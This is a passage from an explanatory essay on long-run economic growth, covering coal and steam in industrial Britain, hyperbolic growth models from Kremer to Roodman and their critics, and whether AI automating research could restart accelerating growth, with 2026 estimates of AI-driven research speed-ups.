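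Even so, *England's early energy transition to fossil fuels* reports an estimate, quoted by Smil, that steam engines burned only a tenth of England's coal in 1800. The horsepower installed in Britain shows how quickly steam then took over.

| Year | Steam horsepower | Other horsepower | Steam's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 35,000 | 135,000 | 21% |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 185,000 | 47% |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 240,000 | 90% |
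| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 183,000 | 98% |

Water power was enough to start mechanising textile production, but power from sources other than steam never doubled, while steam power grew about 276-fold. Without steam, people would have built more waterwheels, but mills and other users already occupied most of the good sites. Britain probably could not have come close to its 1907 power supply without coal.

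White's formula, in which output depends on energy and the efficiency of tools, helps to separate their contributions. If engines became five times as efficient over the century and ran for the same hours, a 276-fold increase in power required about 55 times as much coal. Energy contributed more than efficiency, but people burned so much more coal largely because better engines had made steam power cheap. The economist William Stanley Jevons argued in 1865 that greater efficiency would increase coal consumption for this reason.

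The two large studies are therefore compatible. Metalworkers developed their skills partly because coal heat was cheap, and those skills made the new machines possible. At first, these machines ran mainly on water power. Once engineers had improved the steam engine, coal supplied the power for growth on a scale that water and wood could not have supported, and cities near coalfields grew faster than others. On this account, coal alone did not start growth, but Britain could not have continued to grow in much the same way without it.

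Ideas do not fully explain why Britain came first. Mokyr himself asks why only Britain had an Industrial Revolution when other European nations took part in the same wider developments. Hallmann, Hanlon and Rosenberger (2026) still list practical science, apprenticeships, stable institutions, high wages and natural resources as rival explanations.

### Whether this break outweighs everything before it

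In a personal project, *How big a deal was the Industrial Revolution?*, Luke Muehlhauser (2017) compared the Industrial Revolution with earlier history. He used six measures of human well-being and power that had usable world averages going back thousands of years: life expectancy, income per person, the share of people in extreme poverty, energy capture, war-making capacity and the share of people living in democracies. For energy and war he relied on Morris's estimates. On his chart, the measures hardly move for millennia, even through the fall of Rome and the Black Death, and then change sharply in the nineteenth century. He concluded that life was awful by modern standards until the Industrial Revolution, and that most things people care about then improved enormously within a century or two.

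*How Sharp a Turn Did Humans Take in the Industrial Revolution?* (2017), a reply to Muehlhauser, accepts that living conditions improved many times over in a short period but questions how sharp the turn was. A linear chart exaggerates the jump, but Muehlhauser notes that it is still visible on a logarithmic chart, as it is in Morris's energy figures.

The choice of measures is a more serious problem. All six are averages or shares, so they can miss a change that mainly increased the number of people. Farming allowed the world's population to grow from millions to hundreds of millions, yet it hardly raises any of Muehlhauser's lines. Counting democracies also guarantees a late rise, since few large states had elected governments before the nineteenth century, and it leaves out egalitarian foragers. Muehlhauser also wanted data on happiness and slavery but could not find any that went back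 far enough.

The six lines also don't share a single cause. Vaccination, clean water and knowledge of germs account for much of the rise in life expectancy, and people could have discovered some of these without steam engines. Muehlhauser's comparison is therefore good evidence that the last two centuries were exceptional for the average person, but weaker evidence that industrialisation produced all of the improvement or mattered more than the farming societies that made it possible.

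AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) compares the size of the world economy with its doubling time, both on logarithmic scales. In what it calls a "very crude analysis", the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on the earlier trend. Growth was far faster after 1800 than before, but if this analysis is right, it was no faster than one would have expected from the long earlier acceleration.

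## Growth curves fitted to all of human history

The Industrial Revolution looked unexceptional on AI Impacts' chart because growth had usually been faster when the world economy was larger. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* gives this as a rough rule: percentage growth rises in line with the size of the economy and the population. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) puts annual growth in world output at 0.03 percent around 5000 BCE, 0.3 percent around 1400 CE, and 3 percent only five centuries later.

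Growth may have accelerated continuously throughout human history, with the agricultural and industrial revolutions as small fluctuations around one long curve. Or history may consist of a few growth modes (long periods in which the economy grew at a roughly constant rate) separated by abrupt changes. If growth has always accelerated, it should keep doing so unless something stops it, but a change of mode may or may not happen again.

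### How a growth curve reaches infinity

The accelerating curve comes from a small change to the equation for exponential growth. If y is output, exponential growth means dy/dt = ay, where a is a fixed percentage rate. To make the rate depend on the size of the economy, add a second constant, b:

dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

The percentage growth rate is now a·y^b. If b is zero, growth is exponential. As the economy expands, the growth rate falls if b is negative and rises if b is positive. With b = 1, the growth rate doubles when the economy doubles in size.

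To solve the equation, collect the terms in y on one side, which gives y^−(1+b) dy = a dt. Integrating from a start of y = 1 at time zero gives (1 − y^−b)/b = at, and therefore

y = (1 − abt)^(−1/b)

The bracket shrinks to zero at t = 1/(ab), and output becomes infinite. If growth is 2 percent now and b = 0.5, this takes 1/(0.02 × 0.5) = 100 years.

| Years from now | Output with b = 0.5 | Growth rate at that moment | Output with steady 2% growth |
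|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2% | 1 |
| 50 | 4 | 4% | 2.7 |
| 75 | 16 | 8% | 4.5 |
| 90 | 100 | 20% | 6.0 |
| 99 | 10,000 | 200% | 7.2 |

The two paths look fairly similar for the first fifty years. The growth rate at any moment equals 1 divided by the product of b and the number of years left, so most of the increase comes at the very end.

No economy can produce an infinite amount, so the equation must fail before that date. The economist David Roodman argues in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) that an infinity shows where a model stops being accurate, because a factor it could safely omit has become important. One such factor is the time ideas take to spread. The equation assumes that each new idea spreads around the world instantly and immediately helps to produce the next one. If ideas take a generation to spread, output can grow enormously but stays finite. In Roodman's example,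 people reinvest output in labour, capital, skills and technology once per generation, and output rises from 1 to 4 to 36. The next value would be 1,764.

Growth can speed up forever without output becoming infinite at any finite time, as in a model the demographer Ronald Lee published in 1988. The date of infinity therefore comes from the particular equation, and the claim worth testing is that b has been positive.

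### The ideas feedback loop

Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives the best-known reason why b might be positive. More people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and higher output supports more people. This works because people can share an idea, such as a better way to plough, without using it up.

Suppose output is A·P^α, where A is technology, P is population and α is less than 1 because land is limited. In a Malthusian world population grows until output per person falls to a subsistence level, m. Setting A·P^α ÷ P equal to m gives

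P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

With α = 0.5, for example, a 1 percent improvement in technology supports about 2 percent more people. If each person is equally likely to have a useful idea, technology improves at the rate gP, where g measures how inventive people are. Population then grows at the rate gP/(1−α), which is the accelerating equation with b = 1. Population size has a much stronger effect here than in Henrich's model, where skill depends on the logarithm of population.

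Ideas may also get harder to find as technology advances. If the rate of improvement is gP/A^β, where a larger β means ideas get harder to find more quickly, the same steps give b = 1 − β(1−α). With α = 0.5 and β = 1, b falls to 0.5, so growth still accelerates. Growth can therefore accelerate despite diminishing returns to research, as long as each improvement leads to enough additional people.

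Kremer fitted the model to estimates of world population since one million BCE. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) compares its own results with a version of Kremer's fit that used data up to 1960 and gave a b of 1.22.

A single series cannot show that population caused the acceleration, since many other things also increased over the same millennia. Kremer therefore compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. If more people produce more ideas, the regions that began with more land and therefore more people should have been more advanced when European ships reconnected them after 1500. The order was broadly as he predicted. Eurasia and Africa, the largest region, had the most advanced technology and about 5 people per square kilometre. The Americas had cities and farming but only about 0.4 people per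 square kilometre. Australia's people were foragers, with a density of about 0.03. Tasmania had an even simpler toolkit, and on small Flinders Island the population had died out.

This comparison is better evidence than the world total, because the regions had the same amount of time to develop after the seas rose. But there are only five regions, and they differed in other ways. Eurasia had most of the large animals that people could domesticate, and much of Australia is desert. The densities also don't match the theory at the lower end. Henrich's figure of 4,000 Tasmanians gives about 0.06 people per square kilometre, twice the Australian density.

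### The doomsday formula of 1960

The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot published an accelerating curve for world population in 1960, under the title *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They fitted it to estimates covering about two thousand years:

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent of 0.99 corresponds to a b of just over 1. The formula gives an infinite population at year 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Roodman thinks the choice of a Friday the 13th was a joke, but the formula also gives serious predictions for every earlier year.

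| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For early October 2026, a little over five weeks before doomsday, the formula gives a population of about 1.7 trillion. The actual population is about 8.3 billion.

The forecast was good for thirty years, and if anything too low. Its error was clearer in the population growth rate, which peaked at 2.1 percent in 1968 and has since fallen by half, while the formula implied a rate of 14 percent by 2020. Growth slowed because births fell, from an average of 4.97 children per woman worldwide in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s. Roodman, following Galor, attributes this decline to technology itself, which made education more valuable, so parents had fewer children and invested more in each.

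This is a problem for Kremer's loop, which depends on higher output leading to more people. Davidson dates the break in the loop to around 1880, when people in the leading economies began to have fewer children as they got richer. Output per person in those economies has grown at a roughly constant 2 percent a year since about 1900, as he would expect once the loop had broken. The loop may still have operated earlier, but the formula's failure shows that a curve can fit two thousand years of data and still fail within decades when people's behaviour changes.

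### Hanson's growth modes

Later writers turned from population to total output, whose growth has slowed less. The economist Robin Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, a paper he revised in 2000, used estimates of world output over two million years. He modelled history as a series of exponential modes, each of which starts small within the old economy and eventually outgrows it. To join two modes with outputs x and y, he used the formula

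total = (x^c + y^c)^(1/c)

With c = 1 this is ordinary addition. A higher c makes the change from one mode to the next more sudden, and a c close to zero makes it very gradual. Hanson's best fit has c = 2.4 for the change to farming, which competed with foraging for land and labour. For the change to industry, c is only 0.094, and he suggests farming and industry helped each other.

| Mode | Doubling time | Becomes dominant | Speed relative to previous mode |
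|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BCE | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BCE | 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BCE | 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 CE | 140 times |

Hanson included brains, which are not economic output, as a reference for what was growing before there was a human economy. He then supposed that a new growth mode would be faster than industry by one of the same three factors. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by each factor gives a new doubling time of about 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

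The date of the next growth mode is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as farming or foraging had, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Another way of counting gives 2067 and 2075. Hanson tested his approach by fitting his preferred model only to data up to 1900. The model predicted that output would grow 22-fold during the twentieth century, but output grew 37-fold. A simpler model, a sum of four exponentials, predicted 35-fold growth.

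His estimates of speed also shifted with the details of the model. In June 1998, in *Long-Run Growth Trends*, Hanson (1998) expected a doubling time of between one month and four years. By December 2000, he wrote in the abstract of his paper that the pattern "weakly suggests" a doubling time measured in days. The evidence is weak because it comes from so few transitions.

The curve fits the past well, with an average error of 1.7 percent against 10 percent for the best accelerating curve Hanson tried, but it has more adjustable constants. It has fit less well since he published it. If industry and the older modes contributed equally in 2020, as his estimates imply, the economy should have been growing at about the average of their two rates, or 5.5 percent a year. But world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7 percent a year.

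### Roodman's curve with random shocks

Simple curves treat wars, plagues and lucky inventions as errors around a fixed path. But a plague that kills a third of the population also reduces the number of people who might have had ideas, so it slows growth for generations. Roodman built such shocks into the accelerating equation. In simplified form, his model is

growth rate = a·y^b + δ + ε

Here δ (delta) is a constant gain or loss, such as the wearing out of buildings, and ε (epsilon) is a random shock at each moment. Each shock changes y and therefore all later growth, so the model gives a range of possible histories. In one simulation starting from the world of 10,000 BCE, output explodes by 3000 BCE, while in others it has not exploded by 5000 CE.

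Roodman fitted the model to estimates of gross world product (the value of everything the world economy produces in a year) from 10,000 BCE to 2019. He found b = 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. Starting from output in 2019, the fitted model gives a median date of 2047 for infinite output, with a 95 percent range of 16 years either side. That range doesn't allow for the possibility that the equation is wrong. Roodman doesn't expect infinite output, and treats the result as a sign that the world economy is unstable.

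Roodman also checked where the model fails. For each date, he fitted it only to earlier data and compared actual output with thousands of simulated values. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was higher than in at least 90 percent of the simulations. Three such results in a row would be very unlikely if the model were right, so the nineteenth century looks like a break with the past. The four most recent figures, since 1990, were all low compared with the simulations. Roodman concludes that growth over the last half-century has been slower and steadier than his model predicts.

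Growth in this model equals 1 divided by the product of b and the years left until output becomes infinite. An economy reaching that point in 2047 should have grown by about 6.5 percent in 2019, nearly twice the actual rate of 3.7 percent. Starting from the actual rate instead, and ignoring shocks, moves the date to about 2069. Starting from 2 percent growth moves it to about 2110. A commentator quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* points out that the world economy has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate fell from around 6 percent to 3.5 percent. With b = 0.55, three doublings should have roughly tripled the growth rate. He suspects that growth has already peaked.

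Roodman argues in his defence that steady growth is also hard to explain. In the economist Robert Solow's standard model, growth settles at a constant rate because Solow assumed that technology improves at a constant rate. When Roodman let output affect technology, labour and everything else in the model, steady growth almost never occurred. In two simulations that started with almost the same amounts of technology and capital, one economy exploded after less than two thousand years and the other stayed poor forever. This shows that economic theory can support acceleration, but the theory includes a link from output to population that no longer holds.

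The basic model also leaves out energy and other natural resources. When Roodman added resources that growth depletes, output in the model exploded and then collapsed. He hopes this scenario is unrealistic, because people could change their behaviour or switch to other energy sources.

### How much anyone knows about ancient output

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) argues that there is very little evidence of steady acceleration before modern times. His main objection is to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all go back to one speculative paragraph in Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). McEvedy and Jones themselves joked that they had occasionally "pulled numbers out of the sky" for their early estimates.

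Estimates of ancient output are no better than estimates of ancient population, because economists calculate output from population. Roodman's figure of $1.6 billion for 10,000 BCE is 4 million people multiplied by a subsistence income of $400. Kremer and Hanson both relied on McEvedy and Jones for the period after 10,000 BCE, so the similar patterns they found are not independent evidence.

A small change in one population estimate can remove the acceleration in growth. McEvedy and Jones put world population at 4 million in 10,000 BCE, 170 million in 1 CE and 425 million in 1500.

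| Population in 1 CE | Annual growth, 10,000 BCE to 1 CE | Annual growth, 1 to 1500 CE |
|---|---|---|
| 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% |
| 255 million | 0.042% | 0.034% |

If the population estimate for 1 CE is a third too low, growth slowed slightly instead of speeding up by more than half. Other scholars have put the population in that year as high as 300 million.

When Garfinkel fitted the accelerating equation to population data ending in 1700, he found that b lay roughly between −0.2 and 0.5. This range includes zero, so the data are consistent with constant exponential growth as well as with a curve that accelerates to infinity. He looked for better evidence in archaeological data that use the number of radiocarbon-dated finds to track population. These data suggest that growth surged in particular regions when intensive farming began there. He considers them weak evidence against a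 steady acceleration, but thinks there is about a one in three chance that they are almost uninformative about it.

Garfinkel also doubts that one equation can describe such different economies. Foragers could accumulate little capital, and farming societies depended on plants and muscles for nearly all their energy. Morris found a ceiling on energy capture in farming societies, which gives this view some support.

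The computer scientist Paul Christiano accepted in a reply that the figures for 1 to 1500 CE may be too poor to use, but argued that discarding them removes only one piece of evidence. Growth was clearly slower before farming than after it, and it accelerated over several centuries after 1500, when the data are better. A model with three separate modes has more constants to adjust, so it should fit better even if it is wrong. Garfinkel answered that a single transition could also have taken several centuries. Part of the growth after 1500 was a one-off gain from potatoes and maize, which European ships brought from the Americas.

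Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, even though any value above zero eventually leads to an explosion. Garfinkel agreed that whether b is above zero was the more important question. Roodman accepted that growth may have accelerated in episodes, and said that all of those episodes could be in the past. By the end, they disagreed mainly about how much weight a simple equation deserves when the data are inconclusive. The evidence that growth accelerated over ten thousand years is strong, but the evidence that it did so continuously before 1500 is very weak.

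### What two transitions say about a third

Rejecting the single curve does not make another acceleration unlikely. Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that growth had jumped twice should put the probability of at least one more jump above 50 percent. *A note on historical economic growth* argues that much faster growth this century is possible whether history follows a single curve or consists of separate modes, though the argument for it is somewhat weaker with separate modes.

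The estimated chance of a third transition depends on whether time is measured in years or in doublings of output. Hanson's data include two transitions in two million years, during which output doubled about 26 times. If a transition is equally likely in any year, the chance of another in the next century is about 1 in 10,000. If a transition is equally likely during any doubling, and output continues to double every 19 years, the chance is about 1 in 3.

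Counting doublings makes sense if a larger economy tries more new things and so has more chances to find a faster way to grow. Hanson's estimates fit this idea, since foraging and farming lasted very different lengths of time but similar numbers of doublings, about nine and eight respectively. But two events are hardly enough to estimate a rate, and the 95 percent confidence interval around the one-in-three figure runs from about 5 to 77 percent. The interval also depends on the assumptions that farming and industry were the only transitions and that no physical limit prevents another.

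Past transitions are even weaker evidence of how fast a new mode would be. The human economy provides only two ratios, and Hanson chose which periods to compare after seeing where growth had changed. A forecast of a third transition therefore needs an explanation of what would cause it. If Davidson is right that growth stopped accelerating because richer people had fewer children, it could accelerate again if higher output again increased the number of minds producing ideas. This could happen, for example, if AI systems could replace human researchers.

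## The argument that AI will start a new era of growth

Davidson wrote his 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that wanted to know how soon AI might transform the world. His main argument has four steps:

1. For most of history growth accelerated, because more output supported more people and more people had more ideas.
2. The loop broke in the late nineteenth century, when richer people began to have fewer children, and growth stopped accelerating.
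3. AI systems that could replace people in production and research would restore the loop, because higher output would pay for more AI systems, which would have more ideas.
4. Growth should therefore accelerate again.

Davidson asks whether gross world product could grow by more than 30 percent a year before 2100, which he calls explosive growth. At 30 percent, the world economy would double about every two and a half years, compared with every 23 years at 3 percent.

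Garfinkel's doubts about ancient data weaken the first step, but Davidson has another argument that does not depend on that step. Economists designed many growth models to explain the steady growth of the last century. If they change these models so that machines can do nearly all human work, most of the models predict explosive growth. Davidson adds that even someone who trusts no model should not rule out another jump in growth, since it has risen so much before.

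The same theory implies that economic growth should slow unless AI can do the work of human researchers. The number of researchers has grown exponentially for about 80 years while income per person has risen no faster than before, which suggests that ideas are getting harder to find. As population growth slows, the number of researchers will also grow more slowly. Davidson considers both stagnation and explosive growth plausible.

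Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, made the case to general readers in his 2021 series *The Most Important Century*, emphasizing how quickly a digital workforce could grow. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed the arguments on both sides and found none of the counterarguments decisive. The table compares their probabilities with those of Ajeya Cotra, who was Davidson's colleague when she made her estimate.

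| Forecaster | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI that makes the world economy grow by 20 to 30 percent a year | about 50% by 2050, 80% by 2100 |
| Karnofsky | Transformative AI | about 50% by 2060, two-thirds by 2100 |
| Davidson | Explosive growth this century, if sufficiently advanced AI arrives | 30% |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Widespread automation, then explosive growth, by 2100 | about even |

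The figure for Davidson is the one Erdil and Besiroglu report. His 30 percent can't be multiplied by Cotra's 80 percent, because her definition of the technology already includes its effect on growth. These four opinions aren't independent, since three come from people at Open Philanthropy, which also funded Erdil and Besiroglu's review.

### Morris's projection

Morris reached a similar conclusion without a theory of research. In *Why the West Rules—For Now* (2010), for which he built his index of social development, he projected that the index would rise from about 900 points in 2000 to 5,000 in 2103, a gain over four times as large as the one since the ice age. If all four traits grew equally, each person would capture about 1.3 million kilocalories a day. Morris took seriously the idea that change on this scale would involve people merging with intelligent machines.

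Morris's projection requires only that the Western score keep growing at its twentieth-century percentage rate, whereas Davidson's argument depends on a feedback loop. The score rose 5.3-fold in that century, and another 103 years at the same rate gives a little over 5,000 points. But a large part of the twentieth-century rise came from war-making and information technology, so the projection is weak evidence of how fast output would grow.

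Morris warned against relying on the trend line. He argued that rising social development creates forces that can undermine it, and that climate change, famine, migration, disease and state failure had accompanied earlier collapses. Nuclear weapons could make the next collapse far worse. He presented the coming century as a race between transformation and a disaster he called Nightfall, after a story by Isaac Asimov. His scores illustrate the risk of extrapolating. The Western score nearly doubled between 1000 BCE and 1 CE, from 22 to 43 points. Growth at the same rate would have brought it to about 84 points by 1000 CE, but the actual score was 30.

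### When research on AI speeds itself up

A feedback loop does not guarantee acceleration. Suppose an AI company has a fixed number of computers, and that doubling the efficiency of its software, A, lets those computers run twice as many AI researchers. Improvements also get harder to find as the software gets better. If d measures how quickly they get harder and k is a constant, then

growth rate of A = k × researchers ÷ A^d = k·A^(1−d)

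Growth speeds up if d is less than 1 and slows down if d is more than 1. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes when the first one takes a year.

| Doubling | d = 0.5 | d = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 2 years |
| Third | 6 months | 4 years |
| Fourth | 4.2 months | 8 years |
| Fifth | 3 months | 16 years |

If d is 0.5, doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency reaches infinity after about 41 months. Progress never stops if d is 2, but soon becomes too slow to matter.

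*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) argues that growth towards infinity is harder to achieve than models inspired by economics suggest, because each pass through the loop takes time. If a company needs three months to train and test each new model, it cannot double its efficiency every week just because it has more researchers. Growth could still be faster than exponential without reaching infinity at any date, as in Lee's model of population.

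Erdil and Besiroglu take their estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find from a study of the whole American economy by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues. The estimate corresponds to a d of about 3.1, so each doubling would take more than four times as long as the one before. If AI research is like research in general, automating it would produce a burst of progress that faded. Software may be an exception, but nobody has measured its d well enough to know.

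### When output buys workers

The outlook changes if AI can also do the work of producing goods and services. Erdil and Besiroglu describe output as

Y = A × K^β

where A is technology and K covers all machines, including the computers that run AI workers. Suppose the economy doubles both its spending on research and its stock of machines. By Bloom's estimate, doubling research eventually raises A by a factor of 2^0.32, or about 1.25. Doubling the machines multiplies output by 2^β. If β is 0.9, output rises 2.3-fold, so the economy can more than double its investment in the next round, and growth accelerates. If β is 0.5, output rises only 1.8-fold and growth slows. The dividing line is a β of 0.68.

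The usual argument for a β close to 1 is that copying every factory and every worker should double output. Land, minerals and energy are harder to copy, which would lower β.

Critics can object that a small change in one number turns explosive growth into a slowdown in such models. The objection is strong against the software loop, where the key number is uncertain and may be close to the threshold. It is weaker here, because β can fall well below 1 before the result changes. In a model where output determines every input, steady exponential growth is the more delicate outcome, because it requires the feedback to exactly offset diminishing returns.

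Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could exceed 30 percent a year with no improvement in technology at all. In this version the economy simply invests in more AI workers and more equipment for them. Growth passes 30 percent if

c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one person's work, and s is the share of output that the economy saves and invests. They estimate c from the price of computing hardware and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs, which gives about $15,000. An economy would then need to save 20 percent of its output, as many Western countries have done. The result is sensitive to that guess about the brain. If an AI worker needed ten times as much computation, c would be $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced.

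The economists Trammell and Korinek, who surveyed this literature, reach a compatible conclusion. In a wide range of models, automating production would raise growth dramatically because machines could then build more machines. Automating research would speed up this rise in growth but might not be enough to cause it. The argument is therefore much stronger for AI that can run farms, factories and building sites than for AI that only improves software.

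### Sectors that speed each other up

Many intermediate cases lie between AI that automates only its own research and AI that does all human work. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model these cases as a network of sectors in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. Better software helps engineers design chips, for example, and better chips run more software. Each sector has diminishing returns, but progress in one raises the productivity of research in the others. Higher output also funds more research in all of them.

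Links between fields can make growth accelerate even when neither field could sustain acceleration alone. Suppose that a 1 percent improvement in either software or chip design makes new improvements arrive 0.6 percent faster in both fields. In either field alone, percentage growth would fall, because improvements would arrive only 0.6 percent faster for each 1 percent of progress. When both fields get 1 percent better, improvements in each arrive 1.2 percent faster, and percentage growth rises. If each field sped up the other by only 0.3 percent, the total would be 0.9 percent and percentage growth would fall.

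For any number of sectors, these figures form a matrix with a row and a column for each sector. The matrix's dominant eigenvalue measures the combined strength of all the loops, and growth accelerates when this eigenvalue exceeds 1. In the example, it is 1.2 with the stronger links and 0.9 with the weaker ones.

In one simulation, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI fully automates software research and automates 5 percent of the work in other sectors. Output in the model becomes infinite within six years. As with Roodman's curve, the infinity marks where the model stops being accurate. The simulation does not predict when this automation will arrive. Its most useful result is that so little automation outside software was enough to produce explosive growth in the model.

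Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* draws on mathematical work by two of the same economists to give rough odds that each of three loops could sustain acceleration by itself. The odds are about 50 percent for software, 65 percent for better chip technology and 80 percent for producing more chips. The two chip loops have better odds but are probably slower, because a new chip factory takes years to build, while a new program can run the day it is written.

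### Tasks that stay slow

Even very capable AI may leave some tasks to people, and those tasks may limit how much can be produced. Suppose producing a good requires many tasks in fixed proportions, and AI can speed up tasks that account for 90 percent of the cost. If AI makes those tasks s times as fast and cuts their cost to 1/s of what it was, the same budget buys 1/(0.1 + 0.9/s) times as much of the good.

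| Automated tasks become | Output | Share of cost in the remaining tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No faster | 1 | 10% |
| 10 times as fast | 5.3 | 53% |
| 100 times as fast | 9.2 | 92% |

Output never rises more than tenfold, however fast AI becomes. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that activities whose productivity hardly improves take up a growing share of spending. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, Philippe Aghion and his colleagues use the effect in a model to explain how growth could stay steady despite so much past automation.

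This is a serious objection to endless acceleration, but it allows a long burst of fast growth. A tenfold rise in output over eight years would mean growth of 33 percent a year. If AI later automated most of the remaining tasks, reducing the original share of unautomated tasks from 10 percent to 1 percent, the limit would rise from tenfold to a hundredfold. Davidson and colleagues similarly find that bottlenecks do not prevent an explosion if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The conclusion depends mostly on that condition, and growth theory cannot establish whether the last tasks will be easy or hard to automate.

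AI research has its own bottlenecks. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models, and most of the rest for experiments. A thousand extra AI researchers may achieve little if they have to wait for the same computers. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, who also worked on the 2026 paper, tried in 2025 to estimate how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing power, but their results were inconclusive.

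Better software may also be useful only with larger computers. Cunningham and colleagues report evidence that improvements in AI methods have helped large models more than small ones. In an extreme case they consider, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where T is the computing power used in training and A is the quality of the methods. If T is 100, better methods raise capability until A reaches 100, after which further discoveries do nothing until someone builds a bigger computer. They add that companies may have found methods suited to large computers only because their computers were growing, in which case AI researchers with fixed hardware might find other methods.

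Some improvements also have a low ceiling. A program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed. If AI researchers are best at this kind of optimisation, progress could accelerate for a year or two and then stall.

### Steady growth, expert opinion and regulation

Income per person has grown at a steady 2 percent a year since 1900, which is evidence against explosive growth. Electricity, antibiotics and computers all arrived in that period without producing a lasting acceleration. Davidson gives this record more weight when forecasting the near future, because the data are recent and good, and gives the longer record of acceleration more weight when forecasting the distant future.

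His reply, that growth steadied because the loop had broken, is reasonable, although economists developed the theory after seeing the steady growth. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that explanations treating institutions as more fundamental than the number of researchers also deserve some weight. If those explanations are right, adding billions of AI workers might raise growth less than the models predict.

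In the most thorough survey Davidson could find, every economist thought it at least 90 percent likely that income per person would grow by less than 5 percent a year on average until 2100. Their mean forecast was 2.1 percent. The survey is weaker evidence than it looks, because it included figures for the twentieth century but not earlier periods, did not mention advanced AI, and had no questions about outcomes they thought less than 10 percent likely. The economists rated their own expertise at 6 out of 10 on average.

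Governments could also prevent explosive growth by restricting AI. Erdil and Besiroglu think this is possible but difficult, since it would probably take lasting cooperation between countries that each have strong reasons to stop cooperating, while the cost of training AI falls. Their argument is strongest against a complete halt to AI. Much weaker rules could hold growth below 30 percent for years by delaying the use of AI in medicine or construction. Public opposition already has some effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local resistance led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

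### How strong the feedback is now

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's current strength in September 2026. They ask whether AI progress could accelerate with no growth in staff or computing power, and derive the condition

return to research × effect of AI on research × effect of software on AI > 1

They set the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of AI methods and the effort spent on improving them each roughly tripled every year. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score, and estimate the effect of software on the index at 6.5. The condition then holds if each extra point on the index makes research at least 15 percent more productive (1 ÷ 6.5 ≈ 0.15).

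To estimate the actual gain, they compare two models made by the AI company Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. Anthropic's staff have since reported that AI makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent per point, compounded. Meeting the condition would have required a nearly twelvefold gain.

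So the loop seems to have been a little over half as strong as it would need to be to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff's figure is probably too high, which would make the loop weaker still. But the 9 percent is an average over a period when AI was becoming steadily more useful, so the latest value may be higher. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate in which the efficiency of AI methods improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still tripled, the return to research would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to 7 percent, below the 9 percent gain. The calculation is more useful for showing what researchers need to measure than for settling whether the loop can sustain itself.

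Later that month, the futurist Ramez Naam's essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) questioned the widespread belief that AI will suddenly take off as it gets better at improving itself. Anthropic had also said in its August risk report that it did not believe its models could yet compress two years of progress into one.

The evidence changed in November, when METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, published an investigation of Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR spent 11 weeks examining internal data, including scores for three unreleased models. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR ruled out extra computing power as the explanation and attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research.

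*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes that Anthropic has already met the threshold it set for itself. The threshold is progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic wrote only that it "may imminently meet" this threshold in its public offering documents. METR's range is consistent with either view, since it includes speeds well below double.

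There are also reasons for caution about the source. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, points out that Anthropic commissioned the investigation, removed the most useful evidence from the public version and was about to sell its shares. Cotra and Tom Cunningham both work at METR, though Cotra did not work on this report, so the main estimates come from a small group of people. However, METR's finding went further than Anthropic's statements in August, which one would not expect if METR were merely repeating its client's position.

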